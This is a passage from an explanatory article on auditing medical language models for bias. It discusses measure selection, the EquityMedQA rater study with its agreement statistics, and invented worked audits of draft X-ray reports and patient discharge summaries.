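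Choosing by harm avoids this. Truong and colleagues complain that researchers often pick measures ad hoc, which can hide serious harms behind a false sense of security. They describe four stages of measurement, based on earlier work in the social sciences. Applied to fractures, the stages might be:

1. State the broad concern, such as unequal quality of reports.
2. Define it precisely: patients with a fracture should have the same chance of a correct mention, whatever their group.
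3. Write the scoring procedure, including what counts as a mention.
4. Apply it to a set of patients.

Truong and colleagues argue that people tend to neglect the second stage for generative AI. A researcher who skips it may compute ROUGE by group because the software is available, and then call the result a measure of fairness.

The main objection to choosing one main measure for each use is that whoever chooses it also decides what the audit can find. A hospital that counts only missed fractures won't notice that the model calls women "hysterical". It could also choose which harm to measure after seeing which measure makes its model look good. Fixing the main measure in advance addresses that, and publishing a few secondary measures helps reveal other harms. For a decision about one model in one use, doing both seems better than reporting a full grid of measures or a combined score, because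 readers get an answer and can still see evidence against it.

### Expert and patient raters

People can notice harms that no score was designed to detect. The most detailed attempt to use people to find such harms in medical text is EquityMedQA. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) tested it on Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*. It has 4,619 examples in seven sets of questions designed to provoke biased answers. Some questions contain a prejudiced premise, some concern tropical diseases, and some come in pairs that differ only in the patient's identity or other context, such as location.

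The researchers developed six kinds of bias for raters to look for, with the help of equity experts and physicians:

- the answer is inaccurate for some groups
- it leaves out the experiences of some groups
- it uses stereotypes
- it omits social causes of differences in health
- it fails to challenge a biased premise in the question
- it could deprive some groups of opportunities, resources or information

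Raters used one form to judge whether a single answer was biased, another to judge which of two answers to the same question was more biased, and a third for paired questions. On the third form, they first judged whether the ideal answers to the two questions should differ. Raters disagreed even on this step. Health equity experts thought the ideal answers should differ for 68% of the pairs, and physicians for 57%.

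The study collected 17,099 ratings. Health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of the answers to EquityMedQA questions, compared with 3.0% of the answers to ordinary health questions. To compare the three groups of raters, the researchers had each group rate answers to the same 240 questions, 100 of them adversarial. The agreement figures come from the preprint by Pfohl and colleagues, which reports them in full.

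| | Physicians | Equity experts | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 11 | 9 | 262 |
| Answers biased by majority vote | under 2% | 8% | 21% |
| Answers that at least one of three raters called biased | 20% | 48% | – |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

(The preprint prints the last alpha as 0.24, but its interval of 0.015 to 0.038 implies 0.024.)

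The two agreement statistics look contradictory. Let $P$ be the share of pairs of ratings that agree on whether an answer is biased, and $p$ the share of all ratings that say it is. Then, approximately for alpha,

$$\kappa = 2P - 1, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{1-P}{2p(1-p)}.$$

Kappa measures agreement relative to raters who toss a coin, and alpha measures it relative to raters who call answers biased at random but at the observed rate. The physicians' kappa implies that they agreed 87% of the time. But they called only 7.8% of answers biased, and raters choosing at random at that rate would agree 86% of the time. The equity experts agreed 70% of the time, compared with 66% for random ratings at their rate. Both groups therefore agreed only slightly more often than chance on which answers were biased.

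Pfohl and colleagues point out that raters may disagree because their knowledge and experience differ, rather than because they rate carelessly. This is plausible for questions such as whether an answer is inclusive enough. But when Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts noticed. The other eight missed a factual error, perhaps partly because the physicians and equity experts typically spent just over a minute on each item.

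The choice of raters affects the result too. Younger consumers reported more bias than older ones, and Black consumers more than White ones, so two hospitals with different rater panels could reach different conclusions about the same texts. A rate of biased answers also does not measure the gap between patient groups, so it does not show which group gets the less accurate text.

Several later projects try to make this kind of evaluation cheaper or more clinical. *FairMedQA* (2025) argues that EquityMedQA is expensive and hard to scale because it relies on experts, and offers 4,806 questions with fixed correct answers instead. These are quick to score, but a model could choose the right answer and still explain it in demeaning terms. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, a 2025 study of AI-written nursing care, combines a count of the themes in each text with expert ratings of clinical quality,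 because two texts can cover the same themes but differ in safety or completeness.

Language models could also replace some of the raters. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested this on German answers that physicians had annotated (*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*), and Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) tested it on French ones (*Who Judges the Judge?*). Philipp and colleagues note that models used this way need validation. Validating them for bias will be difficult as long as the human raters agree so little.

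### An audit of draft chest X-ray reports

*Framework for bias evaluation in large language models in healthcare settings*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, proposes a five-step audit in which auditors consult the people concerned, calibrate the model and test it on a specific clinical problem. In the following invented example of such a problem, a model drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. For brevity, the example compares only patients aged 65 and over with younger patients.

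The hospital's radiologists and patient representatives agree that the worst likely harm is a missed finding. A radiologist will probably delete a false finding after looking at the image, but an omission is easier to overlook because nothing in the draft draws attention to it.

**The main measure.** Before running the model, the auditors choose the miss rate for three findings: pleural effusion, lung nodule and pneumothorax. For each finding,

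$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{missed}_{65+}}{\text{present}_{65+}} - \frac{\text{missed}_{<65}}{\text{present}_{<65}},$$

so a positive gap means that older patients are worse served. Two radiologists who have not seen the original reports reread the images to establish which findings are present. The auditors also decide that "cannot exclude a nodule" counts as a mention, and that a gap of up to 5 percentage points is tolerable.

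An advantage of the miss rate is that auditors can include extra patients with a rare finding. This would change F1, which depends on prevalence, but not the miss rate, provided the extra cases are typical.

**The results.** The table gives the number of findings missed out of those present, and a 95% interval for each gap.

| Finding | 65 and over | Under 65 | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
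| Effusion | 60/600 (10%) | 30/300 (10%) | 0 | −4.2 to +4.2 |
| Nodule | 120/400 (30%) | 60/300 (20%) | +10 | +3.6 to +16.4 |
| Pneumothorax | 9/60 (15%) | 12/100 (12%) | +3 | −8.1 to +14.1 |

The model passes on effusion because the 90% interval used for the equivalence test runs from −3.5 to +3.5 points, within the 5-point limit. It misses more nodules in older patients, and the difference remains significant after correction for three comparisons. The audit is inconclusive for pneumothorax. If the true miss rate were 13% in both groups, the audit would need about 775 cases in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 5 points.

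To prevent levelling down, the auditors require that no update raises either group's miss rate.

They also publish the rate of false mentions, because a model that reported a nodule in every patient would never miss one. Suppose the model wrongly mentions a nodule in 5% of patients without one, in both age groups. If the rate were lower for older patients, the model might have a higher threshold for mentioning nodules in them. Because the rates are equal, the model seems to be worse at distinguishing older patients who have a nodule from those who don't.

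Suppose the average GREEN score, a secondary measure, is 2 points higher for older patients. This result and the missed-nodule result can both be right, since GREEN covers much more than nodules. The auditors publish the GREEN result but don't let it offset the missed nodules, because they decided in advance which harm mattered most.

**Similar cases.** Older patients in this example have more small nodules, which are harder to see.

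| Nodule size | 65 and over | Under 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 mm | 76/200 (38%) | 32/100 (32%) |
| 10 mm or more | 44/200 (22%) | 28/200 (14%) |

If half of the nodules in each group were small, the miss rates would be 30% and 23%, a gap of 7 points with an interval of about 0 to 14. Nodule size therefore explains roughly 3 of the original 10 points. The auditors could next compare X-rays taken with the patient standing with those taken in bed. They still report the unadjusted gap, because older patients with small nodules also need the diagnosis.

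The model receives a short note with the image, such as "72-year-old woman, cough". In an identity-swap test, the auditors change the age to 45, keep the image the same and run each version ten times. They count how often the draft mentions the nodule. They don't compare the recommended follow-up, because age can be a good reason to change it. As a control, they change an irrelevant detail, such as the room number.

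If the model mentions the nodule in 70% of runs whichever age is stated, the stated age is not the cause of the gap. The model could still be using signs of age in the image, which this test leaves unchanged.

An omission in the draft causes harm only if the radiologist fails to catch it, so the auditors should also examine the signed reports in a trial. If radiologists catch two-thirds of the missed nodules in both groups, the final miss rates will be 10% in older patients and 6.7% in younger ones, a gap of 3.3 points. If they catch two-thirds in younger patients but only half in older ones, the final rates will be 15% and 6.7%. The gap will then shrink only from 10 points to 8.3, and the ratio between the groups' miss rates will rise from 1.5 to 2.25.

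### A summary that the patient reads alone

Suppose a model summarises a hospital stay and the patient reads the summary at home. The patient may not know enough to spot an error, and an accurate summary can still do harm if the patient misunderstands it.

| Choice | Draft X-ray report | Summary for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm | A missed finding | A patient doing the wrong thing |
| Main measure | Miss rate for each finding | Share of patients who understand what to do |
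| False statements | Secondary measure | As serious as omissions |
| Groups to add | Those with unusual images, such as patients X-rayed in bed | Those who may struggle with the text, such as patients with limited English |
| Swap test | Changes only the note | Changes the whole record |
| Raters | Radiologists | Clinicians for accuracy, patients for clarity and respect |

The auditors could ask patients which medicines to take, when to come back and which symptoms are urgent, and compare their answers with the care plan. Suppose 4% of summaries contain a serious factual error, both for fluent readers of English and for other patients. In a test with 200 patients in each group, 90% of the fluent readers and 72% of the others know when to come back. The gap in accuracy is zero, but the gap in understanding is 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 25.5). A clinical accuracy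 score would not detect this difference. A readability formula might hint at it, but wouldn't show whether patients had understood when to come back.

Because no professional reviews the text before the patient reads it, the hospital should set a minimum for every group as well as a limit on the gap between groups. For example, it could require that at least 90% of patients in each group understand each instruction.

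The identity-swap test is more informative here because the input is text, so auditors can change the patient's stated identity throughout the record and count the instructions that appear in only one version. They can also have patients rate the tone. Raters agree poorly about bias, so each summary needs several raters, and auditors should publish both the majority verdict and the share of summaries to which at least one rater objected. In the EquityMedQA study, a physician-only panel would have found bias by majority vote in fewer than 2% of the answers, compared with 21% for consumers. It's not clear which figure is closer to the truth, but consumers are more like the people who will read the summaries.

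Adjusting for case mix also needs more care. Comparing patients with similarly complicated records is reasonable, because patients who take more medicines need more explained to them, but comparing only patients who read equally well is harder to justify. Truong and colleagues list literacy among the factors that might justify a difference in outcome, and for some software it might. But a patient who reads poorly needs to know when to come back as much as anyone else, and adjusting for literacy could make the 18-point gap disappear without helping any patient understand the summary.
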